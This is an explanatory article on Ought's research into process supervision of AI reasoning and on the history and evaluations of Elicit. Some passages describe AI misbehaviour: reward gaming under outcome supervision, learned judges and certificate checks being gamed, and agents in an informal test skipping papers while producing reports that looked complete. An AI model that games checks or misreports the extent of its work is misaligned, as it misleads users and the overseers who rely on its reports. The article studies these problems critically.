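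The adherence result is weaker than it looks. For 79 of the 135 answers, the paper gave no information about adherence, so a program that always replied "not mentioned" would have scored 59%, which is above the baseline and only about eleven points below the final program. A better way of choosing paragraphs raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, and showing the model examples of good answers raised it to 70%. Reppert and colleagues also tried adding a step to discard redundant paragraphs and another to fill in missing context, but each lowered accuracy from 61% to 54%. The best evidence that the method generalises is that the best program for adherence also did best on Qasper, which covers a different field.

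All of these tasks had known answers, and the developers used those answers to locate the faulty steps. Visible steps evidently make a program easier to repair. But the 2022 argument depends on people supervising the steps well when nobody knows the answer, which is harder.

### Checking summaries claim by claim

George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, used the same approach to catch invented claims, meaning claims in a summary that its sources do not support. Their program splits a summary into claims and asks a model how likely each one is to be supported. It then multiplies the probabilities:

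$$P_{summary} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_{claim_i}$$

If a summary makes ten claims and each is 95% likely to be supported, the chance that all ten are supported is about 60%, assuming that one error doesn't make another more likely.

They tested the method on 4,000 items from HaluEval, a benchmark that includes summaries with subtle made-up details. With GPT-4, the method was right 76.2% of the time, a record for the benchmark. But GPT-4 scored 75.5% when it reasoned through the whole summary, so the difference is too small to mean much. ChatGPT, the weaker model, scored 71.2% with a separate call for each claim and 63.3% when one call did all the checking. Splitting the work helped the weaker model more, which is a concern for a method that should keep working as AI improves.

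George and Stuhlmüller then had models summarise research abstracts in answer to 200 real Elicit searches. The average GPT-4 summary contained an estimated 0.84 invented claims. When the program passed its criticisms back and asked for a revision, the average fell to 0.46 for GPT-4, from 1.55 to 0.95 for Claude 2, and from 0.62 to 0.49 for ChatGPT. Simply telling GPT-4 to find and fix its own false claims had increased the number detected by more than a third.

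These figures are rough. The two checked about a hundred verdicts by hand and agreed with every "supported" verdict but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones, so they reduced all the counts by a third. The same kind of checker guided the revisions and counted the remaining errors, so part of the improvement may come from summaries that pass the check without being more accurate. The models are now several generations old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

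### Process and outcome in mathematics

Mathematics allows a cleaner comparison of the two kinds of supervision, because a computer can check the final answer and a person can mark each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared them on school-level problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, citing Stuhlmüller and Byun's concerns about outcome supervision. A model trained on final answers alone got 23.5% of the problems wrong, nearly the same as the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human solutions.

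The reasoning differed much more. Uesato and colleagues counted how often the working contained a mistake when the final answer was correct. The lowest rate was 12.4% for models trained directly on final answers, without human solutions to imitate, and 3.8% for the best process-based method. Those rates are noisy because the people marking the steps often disagreed, but the gap supports the worry that outcome supervision rewards right answers reached by wrong reasoning.

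Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which score other models' solutions. When a reward model learned only from final-answer labels, its scores matched people's marks for the steps more closely than they matched those labels. Training against its scores cut reasoning mistakes to 5.5%, so final-answer labels, which are easier to collect, could provide much of the benefit of marking steps by hand.

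Process supervision did better in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study that used harder problems. People labelled 800,000 steps as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and a reward model learned to predict the labels. The model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, as George and Stuhlmüller later did for claims. When it chose among many attempts at each problem, its choice was right 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

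The two reward models had learned from very different data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of supervision varied, and process supervision again performed better. But they used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote the solutions, and gaming would be most likely to appear during that training.

### Reasoning models and the hundred papers

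The next big advance came mostly from supervising outcomes. Developers had models write out long chains of reasoning and rewarded them when the final answer was correct or the code passed its tests. The resulting reasoning models are extremely good at mathematics and programming, as Stuhlmüller acknowledged in The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 podcast interview with him and Byun. Stuhlmüller and Byun had called the competition between process and outcome supervision undecided, but outcome supervision has won for tasks with checkable answers. Their case for process supervision rested on tasks without such answers, and success in mathematics is weak evidence of how well outcome supervision works on those.

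Later research has made the two approaches harder to distinguish, because some supervision scores individual steps but still depends on outcomes. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step* (2025) points out that a reward model can score steps without learning from feedback on steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes such models for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by taking many actions. Often nobody can say whether a single action was correct, so developers estimate its value from how the task turned out.

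*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also questions the claim that process supervision prevents gaming. A learned judge of steps can be as easy to game and as hard to inspect as a learned judge of results. The paper proposes that each step declare the kind of input it takes and the kind of output it returns, so that ordinary code can check them. Such code rejects malformed answers however persuasive they are, but it can still accept a well-formed answer that is false.

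Stuhlmüller responded to the success of reasoning models by describing an informal test he had run a couple of days before the interview. He and his colleagues asked several AI agents, including Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit's own, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. They then asked how many papers the agents had actually analysed, and models responded that they had not done all 100. Stuhlmüller calls this a failure of process. In his view, developers train models to produce reports that look right, and a reader who saw only the report would not have noticed the missing work.

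The test is an anecdote from someone who sells an alternative, and he gave no figures. The result can also be explained by a weak outcome measure. Anyone who had asked for a table with a finding and a quotation from each paper would have noticed the gap without watching the agent work. Stuhlmüller said it is still an open question whether to fix this by checking outputs better or by checking the process better. Elicit's solution is to have ordinary code loop over the papers, so that the model can't skip any.

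### Certificates of reasoning

Stuhlmüller proposes combining the two kinds of checking by having each answer carry a certificate that a reader can check to confirm that the right reasoning took place. In mathematics, a formal proof does this, regardless of how the mathematician found it. Other fields have nothing as good, but Stuhlmüller suggests that a certificate there might include citations, a list of what the system examined, and an account of how the conclusion would change if the inputs were different.

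Some answers are much easier to prove than others. If someone asks whether any published paper refutes a claim, one such paper is enough to prove that the answer is yes. To justify answering no, the system has to describe how it searched and show that the search would have found such a paper if one existed.

Part of the evidence already exists in agents' tool calls, the recorded requests they make to open files or run searches. These are a more reliable record than a model's written reasoning, which companies often hide and readers can't be sure how far to trust. If an agent never opened a paper's methods section, a confident statement about the methods can't have come from reading it. But opening the section doesn't prove that the agent used it properly.

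Byun learned from ICE that reading through a long trace in order is an inefficient way to check it. Other checks may work better, such as altering an assumption to see whether the conclusion changes, or looking for claims that contradict each other. These checks are useful for testing a finished model, but Stuhlmüller is more pessimistic about using them as a reward in training, because the model would learn to game them by producing certificates that satisfy whatever the checks happen to cover.

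### Why reason in words?

Supervising how AI systems reason is easier if they keep reasoning in words. They could instead pass long lists of numbers from one step to the next, which researchers call neuralese. Numbers can carry more detail, and the history of end-to-end training suggests that systems using neuralese should outperform those that reason in words. Stuhlmüller hopes they don't, and said he would have expected them to have had more success by now. He thinks words may also have an advantage for the models themselves, because words are discrete and so allow errors to be corrected.

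He thinks digital computers replaced analog ones for roughly the same reason. Suppose a machine passes the number 7 through a hundred steps, and each step adds an error of up to 0.1. If the errors are all in the same direction, the final number could be off by as much as 10. If the machine rounds to the nearest whole number after every step, it still has exactly 7 at the end. Words work similarly, since a listener who hears a slightly garbled word can usually tell which one the speaker meant, so the error isn't passed on.

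If he is right, developers have a practical reason to keep reasoning in words even if they don't care about supervision, which would strengthen the weak case that process-based systems will become locked in. But rounding corrects only small errors. In the azithromycin example, the model answered "yes" when it should have answered "no", and the program passed on the wrong word unchanged. Words also lose information. Nobody can describe a face well enough for someone else to draw it exactly, and Stuhlmüller accepts that numbers may work better for problems such as how proteins move. The error-correction argument also doesn't require that people understand the words, because a private code of discrete symbols would have the same advantage.

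## Elicit: from research project to public benefit corporation

Since 2021, Stuhlmüller has pursued these ideas mainly through a product he builds with Jungwon Byun. She came to Ought in 2019 from financial technology, with a background in marketing. She had wanted to found a company for years and had been interested in AI tools for mental health since 2015, when she thought neither she nor the technology was ready. A mutual friend introduced the two, and Byun found that Stuhlmüller's posts on Ought's website read like her own writing. They recalled on Latent Space that they vetted each other with a document of questions that grew to about 50 pages. Ought already existed, but Stuhlmüller considers her a cofounder because Ought and Elicit became so different from what he had started.

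Both describe themselves as product people. Byun argues that a published finding helps nobody until someone else builds it into a tool, whereas a product reaches people directly. Having a product also helped Ought's research, because users brought real tasks and Ought no longer had to guess which ones to study. But in its 2022 question-and-answer session, Ought acknowledged that an impressive research result might be useless to customers, and that the best way to improve a product might simply be to use a bigger model, which would teach the researchers nothing about alignment.

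### From forecasts to literature reviews

Ought's staff first thought of building a tool for reviewing research literature, but dropped the idea because they expected many others to do it. The first version of Elicit instead helped people forecast political events, such as whether China would invade Taiwan, by turning their vague beliefs into probability distributions. After a few months, the staff decided that forecasters needed good research more than help with probabilities. By then OpenAI had also released GPT-3, which could attempt so many kinds of task that a general research assistant looked possible.

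They didn't know what such an assistant should do, so they tried tools for finding experts and for asking better research questions. Meanwhile, people kept signing up through a web page that explained almost nothing. A form asked them why they had come, and the overwhelming majority wanted help with literature reviews. Byun thought this sounded hard and didn't want to work on it, but she agreed to try if the team released a feature every week and doubled its users every month, so that if the project failed, it would fail quickly.

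Stuhlmüller wrote the first version of Elicit in a weekend and remembers it as really bad. A user could ask how creatine affects cognition and get back a list of claims, many of them irrelevant. The team printed examples and put them on the wall to shame themselves into improving the tool. By August 2022, about 45,000 people had tried Elicit and 10,000 used it each month.

The team modelled Elicit on the systematic review, in which researchers follow a fixed procedure to find, screen and summarise all the research on a question. Byun described a review as taking about five people over a year. They might start with 10,000 papers and narrow them down to between 50 and a few hundred. Two people then extract the same details from each paper, and a third checks them. Elicit turned this process into a table with a row for each paper and a column for each question. One column might show how many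 people took part in each study, and a user interested only in rats could rewrite the instruction for that column.

In March 2024 the company added notebooks, its fourth attempt since 2021 at letting users chain such steps together. Stuhlmüller preferred them to a chat window because a notebook defines a process. A researcher can get the steps right on a few papers and then run them on thousands.

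### The spin-out

In September 2023, Elicit became a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. Ought sold its intellectual property to the new company, and most of Ought's staff moved there. Ought's independent board, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, made the decision with advice from nonprofit lawyers and an independent valuation. Ought kept an equity stake in Elicit and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume work if Elicit returned profits to investors.

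The board said a company could raise the money to expand, which would serve Ought's mission of using machine learning to help people answer hard questions. It also thought the sale made financial sense for Ought apart from the mission, given the value of the stake. The board's statement doesn't include the sale price or the size of the stake, so outsiders can't use it to check that judgment. The three directors had no conflicting interest in the new company, though Evans and Christiano had long-standing ties to Stuhlmüller and Ought.

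The seed round raised $9 million, about as much as all the grants to Ought listed earlier combined. According to Elicit, the venture fund Fifty Years led the round, and the individual investors included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. In February 2025, Elicit announced another $22 million round, led by Spark Capital and Footwork, at a valuation of $100 million. It said it would expand from academic research into decision-making across industries.

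In the 2022 session, a year before the sale, Ought's staff described the tension between useful research and a useful product, and guessed that they would find it harder to make good choices as a for-profit. Byun said in 2024 that the change had been uneventful, since the team had already been releasing features every week. She argued that the mission and the business depend on each other, because nobody will pay for a research tool that doesn't help them find the truth.

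That is true only to the extent that customers can judge the answers. A company whose customers can't check every answer may be tempted to settle for reports that merely look right, as Stuhlmüller says AI developers do. The legal form offers limited protection, because directors must consider the public purpose but may still give profit more weight.

### How the product works now

For about a year after Elicit introduced notebooks, its main addition was a systematic review workflow with a fixed sequence of steps: search, screen, extract, and write. The workflow was reliable but inflexible. AI agents could adapt more easily, but they didn't reliably do all the work, as Stuhlmüller's test with 100 papers later showed. In March or April 2025, the company began to rebuild Elicit around agents and designed a small programming language to constrain them.

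When a user makes a request, the agent writes a program in this language, and ordinary software runs it. An invented example in simplified Python gives the idea:

```
papers = search("liver damage from drug X")
relevant = [p for p in papers if screen(p, "reports liver tests in patients")]
table = [extract(p, ["dose", "patients", "injuries"]) for p in relevant]
write_report(table)
```

The agent decides which steps suit the request, and every document then goes through the same steps, even when there are thousands. A large model can write the program while smaller, cheaper ones do the screening and extraction. Elicit picks the models itself because users would find their differences hard to judge. In one of Elicit's comparisons, Claude Opus 4.5 extracted data more accurately than Gemini 3 Pro, but a larger share of Gemini's claims had direct support in the evidence.

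Byun told The Cognitive Revolution that no other model can guarantee the same process for every document. Stuhlmüller was more cautious in the same interview, saying he believed Anthropic had recently launched a workflow feature with similar properties. The guarantee ensures only that every paper gets a call to `extract`, which uses a language model that can misread the paper.

Academics and other individuals are Elicit's largest group of users. Much of its recent commercial effort has focused on drug companies, and seven of the top 20 life sciences firms are customers, according to the podcast's introduction. Early-stage researchers at these companies use Elicit to rank thousands of genes or possible drug targets by comparing them in tournaments. Later, other teams use it to justify a drug's benefits to regulators and insurers.

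The company had 12 employees in spring 2024. Its monthly users grew from 200,000 at the spin-out to 400,000 in February 2025. Elicit now advertises more than 5 million researchers, though that figure isn't a monthly count. *Introducing Routines* (Annamalai, 2026) describes one of its newest features, in which the agent repeats a piece of research every day or week, updates the summary and reports what has changed.

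### Does it find the right papers?

*Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) is the most informative outside test of Elicit's search. Lau and Golder took four published reviews, gave Elicit each review's question in February or March 2025, and adjusted its screening criteria to match the review's. Elicit retrieved the 500 papers it ranked most relevant and then screened them.

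| Review | Studies in the original | Missed by Elicit's search | Found but screened out | Kept | Eligible studies only Elicit found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 56 | 31 | 11 | 14 | 2 |
| Physical activity | 50 | 27 | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| Fertility treatment | 48 | 12 | 4 | 32 | 4 |
| Breast reconstruction | 41 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

On average, Elicit ended up with 39.5% of the eligible studies, compared with 94.5% for the traditional searches. The traditional searches were bound to score well because the list of eligible studies consisted of what they had found plus 11 that Elicit added. Still, Elicit's search missed 91 eligible studies, 76 of which were in Semantic Scholar, the database it was searching, so the main problem was ranking rather than coverage. During screening, Elicit also kept nine papers from before 2015 despite an explicit cut-off at that year, and rejected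 an eligible paper that scored exactly 4.8 because papers had to score above 4.8.

Lau and Golder found Elicit much more precise than traditional searches, with 41.8% of the papers it kept being eligible, against 7.55%. However, they measured Elicit's precision after screening and that of the traditional searches before it. By their counts, only about 6% of the papers Elicit retrieved were eligible before screening, so most of the advantage came from the screening.

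The company's recent figures are far better. In May 2026 Pradyumna Prasad, who works on evaluation at the company, reported that Elicit found 95% of the relevant studies across 994 reviews from Cochrane, which is known for its rigorous medical reviews. It scored 97% for screening abstracts, 99% for screening full papers and 96% for extracting data. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* appears to describe the same test, and adds that full-text screening correctly rejected only 70.1% of irrelevant papers. Keeping some irrelevant papers to avoid losing relevant ones is a reasonable trade, because a person can discard the extra papers later but wouldn't know if a relevant one was missing.

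Elicit's search has probably improved since early 2025, but Lau and Golder's results aren't directly comparable with those in *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs* (Prasad, 2026). Lau and Golder's 39.5% includes losses at screening, and their search alone found 53% of the original studies. Recall also depends on how many results are counted, and Prasad counted only the first 50 papers for each question in a biomedical benchmark. Within that limit, Elicit found 60.3% of the relevant papers, and the best of four web search services found 40.3%.

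### Does it copy the right facts?

More outside researchers have tested extraction, and their results range from about half right to nearly all right. Much of the spread comes from how they counted omissions. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, compared seven kinds of information that Elicit extracted from 20 medical trials with trained reviewers' summaries. Only 4.3% of Elicit's answers were wrong or different, but 45.7% left out something important. Of the 20 answers about treatment effects, 19 were incomplete.

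In *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method*, a test on glaucoma reviews, 51.4% of Elicit's 1,274 answers were accurate, 13.7% were imprecise, 22.4% were missing and 12.5% were wrong. Here too, omissions and vague answers outnumbered errors. ChatPDF did somewhat better, with 60.3% of its answers accurate. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues reported higher scores for Elicit and ChatGPT, between 88.8% and 92.2% on measures that combine correctness and completeness, although 4% of the extracted data was invented.

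In *Evaluating the AI Tool "Elicit" as a Semi-Automated Second Reviewer*, Hilkenmeier, Pelzer and colleagues (2025) checked 602 data points from 43 studies on psychology and skin conditions against answers they had settled by consensus. Elicit was right 81.4% of the time and the human reviewers 86.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, though this doesn't show that the two are equally good. Whenever the human and Elicit gave the same answer, it was correct, so the researchers suggest replacing the second of the two human extractors with Elicit and having people look only at the disagreements.

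Elicit promises the same process for every paper, so consistency matters as well. Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, refined 90 instructions on eight papers from each of seven reviews. Seventy of them exceeded 87% accuracy, but they tended to be less accurate on new papers. When the researchers repeated the work from different accounts, 90% of the extracted values matched, but only 46% of the supporting quotations and 30% of the stated reasons did. In Elicit's high-accuracy mode, 77% of the values matched, but none of the reasons did. Different reasons can both be sound, but checking the reasons from one run doesn't verify those from another.

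The company's earlier evaluation is weaker evidence than these studies. Elicit claimed 94% extraction accuracy on 128 carefully checked answers, with a language model as the judge. That judge agreed with people 89% of the time, which is not often enough to measure an error rate of 6%. The same post cites the German consulting firm VDI/VDE, which counted 1,502 correct extractions and 9 incorrect ones, far better than the results of any academic test. The academic tests covered Elicit's search and extraction tools, but the newer research agent still needs a test of this kind.

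### Probabilities that won't stay put

Elicit is now trying to help with decisions, where the answer isn't in any paper. Stuhlmüller thinks current models have a basic weakness here. Suppose someone asks how likely a clinical trial is to fail, and the model estimates 30%. If the person then asks whether it has considered how often trials fail on average, the model raises its estimate. If they mention that the molecule has little research behind it, the estimate changes again. An expert would usually reply that they had already taken these factors into account.

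Suppose 60% of similar trials fail, so the odds of failure are 3 to 2, and the evidence about this particular trial divides those odds by 3.5. The odds of failure become 3 to 7, or 30%. Reminding a model that 60% of such trials fail should not change its estimate. If it multiplies the odds by 3/2 again, it counts the same fact twice and arrives at 39%.

Stuhlmüller gave no measurements and said he can't predict what will sway a model's answers. In 2024 Byun had called models' reported confidence fairly well calibrated, but she was talking about narrower questions, such as whether a model had found a study's sample size. A model can do well on those and still give inconsistent answers about whether a drug will work.

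Elicit's *Planning is unsolved*, which the podcast's host attributed to Stuhlmüller, extends the complaint to plans. Models are getting better at planning their own long tasks, such as making a program pass its tests, but they don't necessarily help people plan to the same extent. The essay argues that they show no sign of having built a coherent picture of the situation. Plans also rarely get quick feedback, the difficulty that led Ought to process supervision, so anyone judging a plan has to check whether the planner considered the right evidence and uncertainties.

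The essay proposes using a language model to generate many ways in which a drug trial might unfold, with different rates of enrolment, numbers of dropouts and results from competitors. Another model then looks for plans that work across these futures. A plan that seems sound may fail in every future where patients enrol slowly. The method's weak point is that a plan can work across the simulated futures and still fail in a way that none of them included. The essay ends by inviting drug companies to join an early-access programme, so it is partly an advertisement.

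The podcast's host suggested that planning may matter less now that software is cheap to build, because a company can launch everything and see what works. Stuhlmüller replied that many choices don't allow this. For example, a patient can usually join only one clinical trial, or two at most. He has tried automating his own weekly planning, and he hates the fully automatic version, which makes plans too complicated and misses what he is trying to do.

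### World models that people can read

To address both problems, he proposes giving the model an explicit account of the situation, which he calls a world model. He once used Elicit to find about 5,000 relevant papers on treating a particular cancer, too many for a language model to reason about coherently at once. A model could instead read them one at a time and update a shared set of notes. Plain text files would be flexible, but Stuhlmüller wants notes that can support three kinds of question: what will happen to this patient, what would happen if the patient took a different drug, and whether an earlier patient would have lived longer on that drug.

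Data that support a decent prediction can still lead to a bad recommendation. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, those who take it may die sooner than those who don't, even though it helps everyone who takes it. Someone with records of only who took the drug and who died could predict deaths fairly well, but might wrongly recommend against the drug. Researchers already have formal models that distinguish predicting an outcome from choosing a treatment, and Stuhlmüller's early work on probabilistic programs belongs to the same tradition. He now wants language models to write and revise such formal models, which people once had to build by hand.

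Stuhlmüller wants different formats for different subjects. Arrows suit a biological mechanism in which an antibody has to bind before a cell releases a substance, while a spreadsheet suits a company's forecast of its users and revenue. The difficulty is keeping the two consistent, so that a change in one carries over to the other. He calls this ongoing research.

A world model could make the probability estimates more stable, because anyone who asked about average failure rates could see whether an estimate already included them. It would also let a system keep learning in a form that people can inspect, unlike a model's internal weights. But a coherent account can still be wrong. For example, if Elicit omits the size of a treatment's effect from its notes on a trial, everything it builds on those notes will lack it too.

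### Better reasoning, and faster AI

When the host asked whether AI is improving the way people reason, Stuhlmüller compared the situation to someone who has jumped off a roof and says, halfway down, that it's going well so far. He thinks he gets better answers than he used to, but the most important decisions, by governments and large AI projects, are still to come, and he thinks AI could make them better or worse. Developers optimise models to look good and persuade, which could harm collective reasoning. But a society that got better at finding the truth might also get better at seeing which tools to build next, and those tools could improve its reasoning further.

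Stuhlmüller advises people to ask themselves whether AI is really helping them think, though their own judgment may not be enough. In a study he cited by the evaluation group METR, engineers believed that AI had made them more productive when it had slightly slowed them down.

Elicit could also help people find support for what they already believe. Ought conceded in 2022 that Elicit might give such users a slight advantage. Ought had added a feature that looks for papers with opposing conclusions, and it avoided ranking papers by citation count. These measures help people who reach one-sided conclusions by accident, but they won't stop people from seeking such conclusions deliberately.

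In October 2023, Elicit summed up its contribution to AI safety as strengthening epistemics (how well people form their beliefs) and pioneering process supervision. According to the earlier session, Ought hoped a small company could have a wider effect by showing that a system with understandable steps could compete with the usual approach, so that other developers would adopt it out of self-interest.

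Several people in that session worried that the work would do harm. One asked whether it is wise to speed up research at all, given that AI research would speed up too. Another pointed out that people can use a tool for good reasoning to plan almost anything, including military robots. Ought replied that every tool has some unintended uses, but a tool made for careful research will help careful research most. It could also monitor how people used Elicit and restrict misuse.

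That answer addresses misuse better than it addresses speed, because a researcher who uses Elicit to build a more capable AI system isn't misusing it. In its 2023 funding announcement, the company named OpenAI among the places where researchers used Elicit, and it gave two sample questions, one of which was a request for all the datasets used to study logical reasoning. The effect on speed is probably small, because Elicit helps with reading papers, which is only one part of AI research, and Stuhlmüller says the company isn't training a foundation model. But this also limits the benefit, because however carefully Elicit arranges the steps, the models that carry them out come mostly from companies that train them on outcomes.
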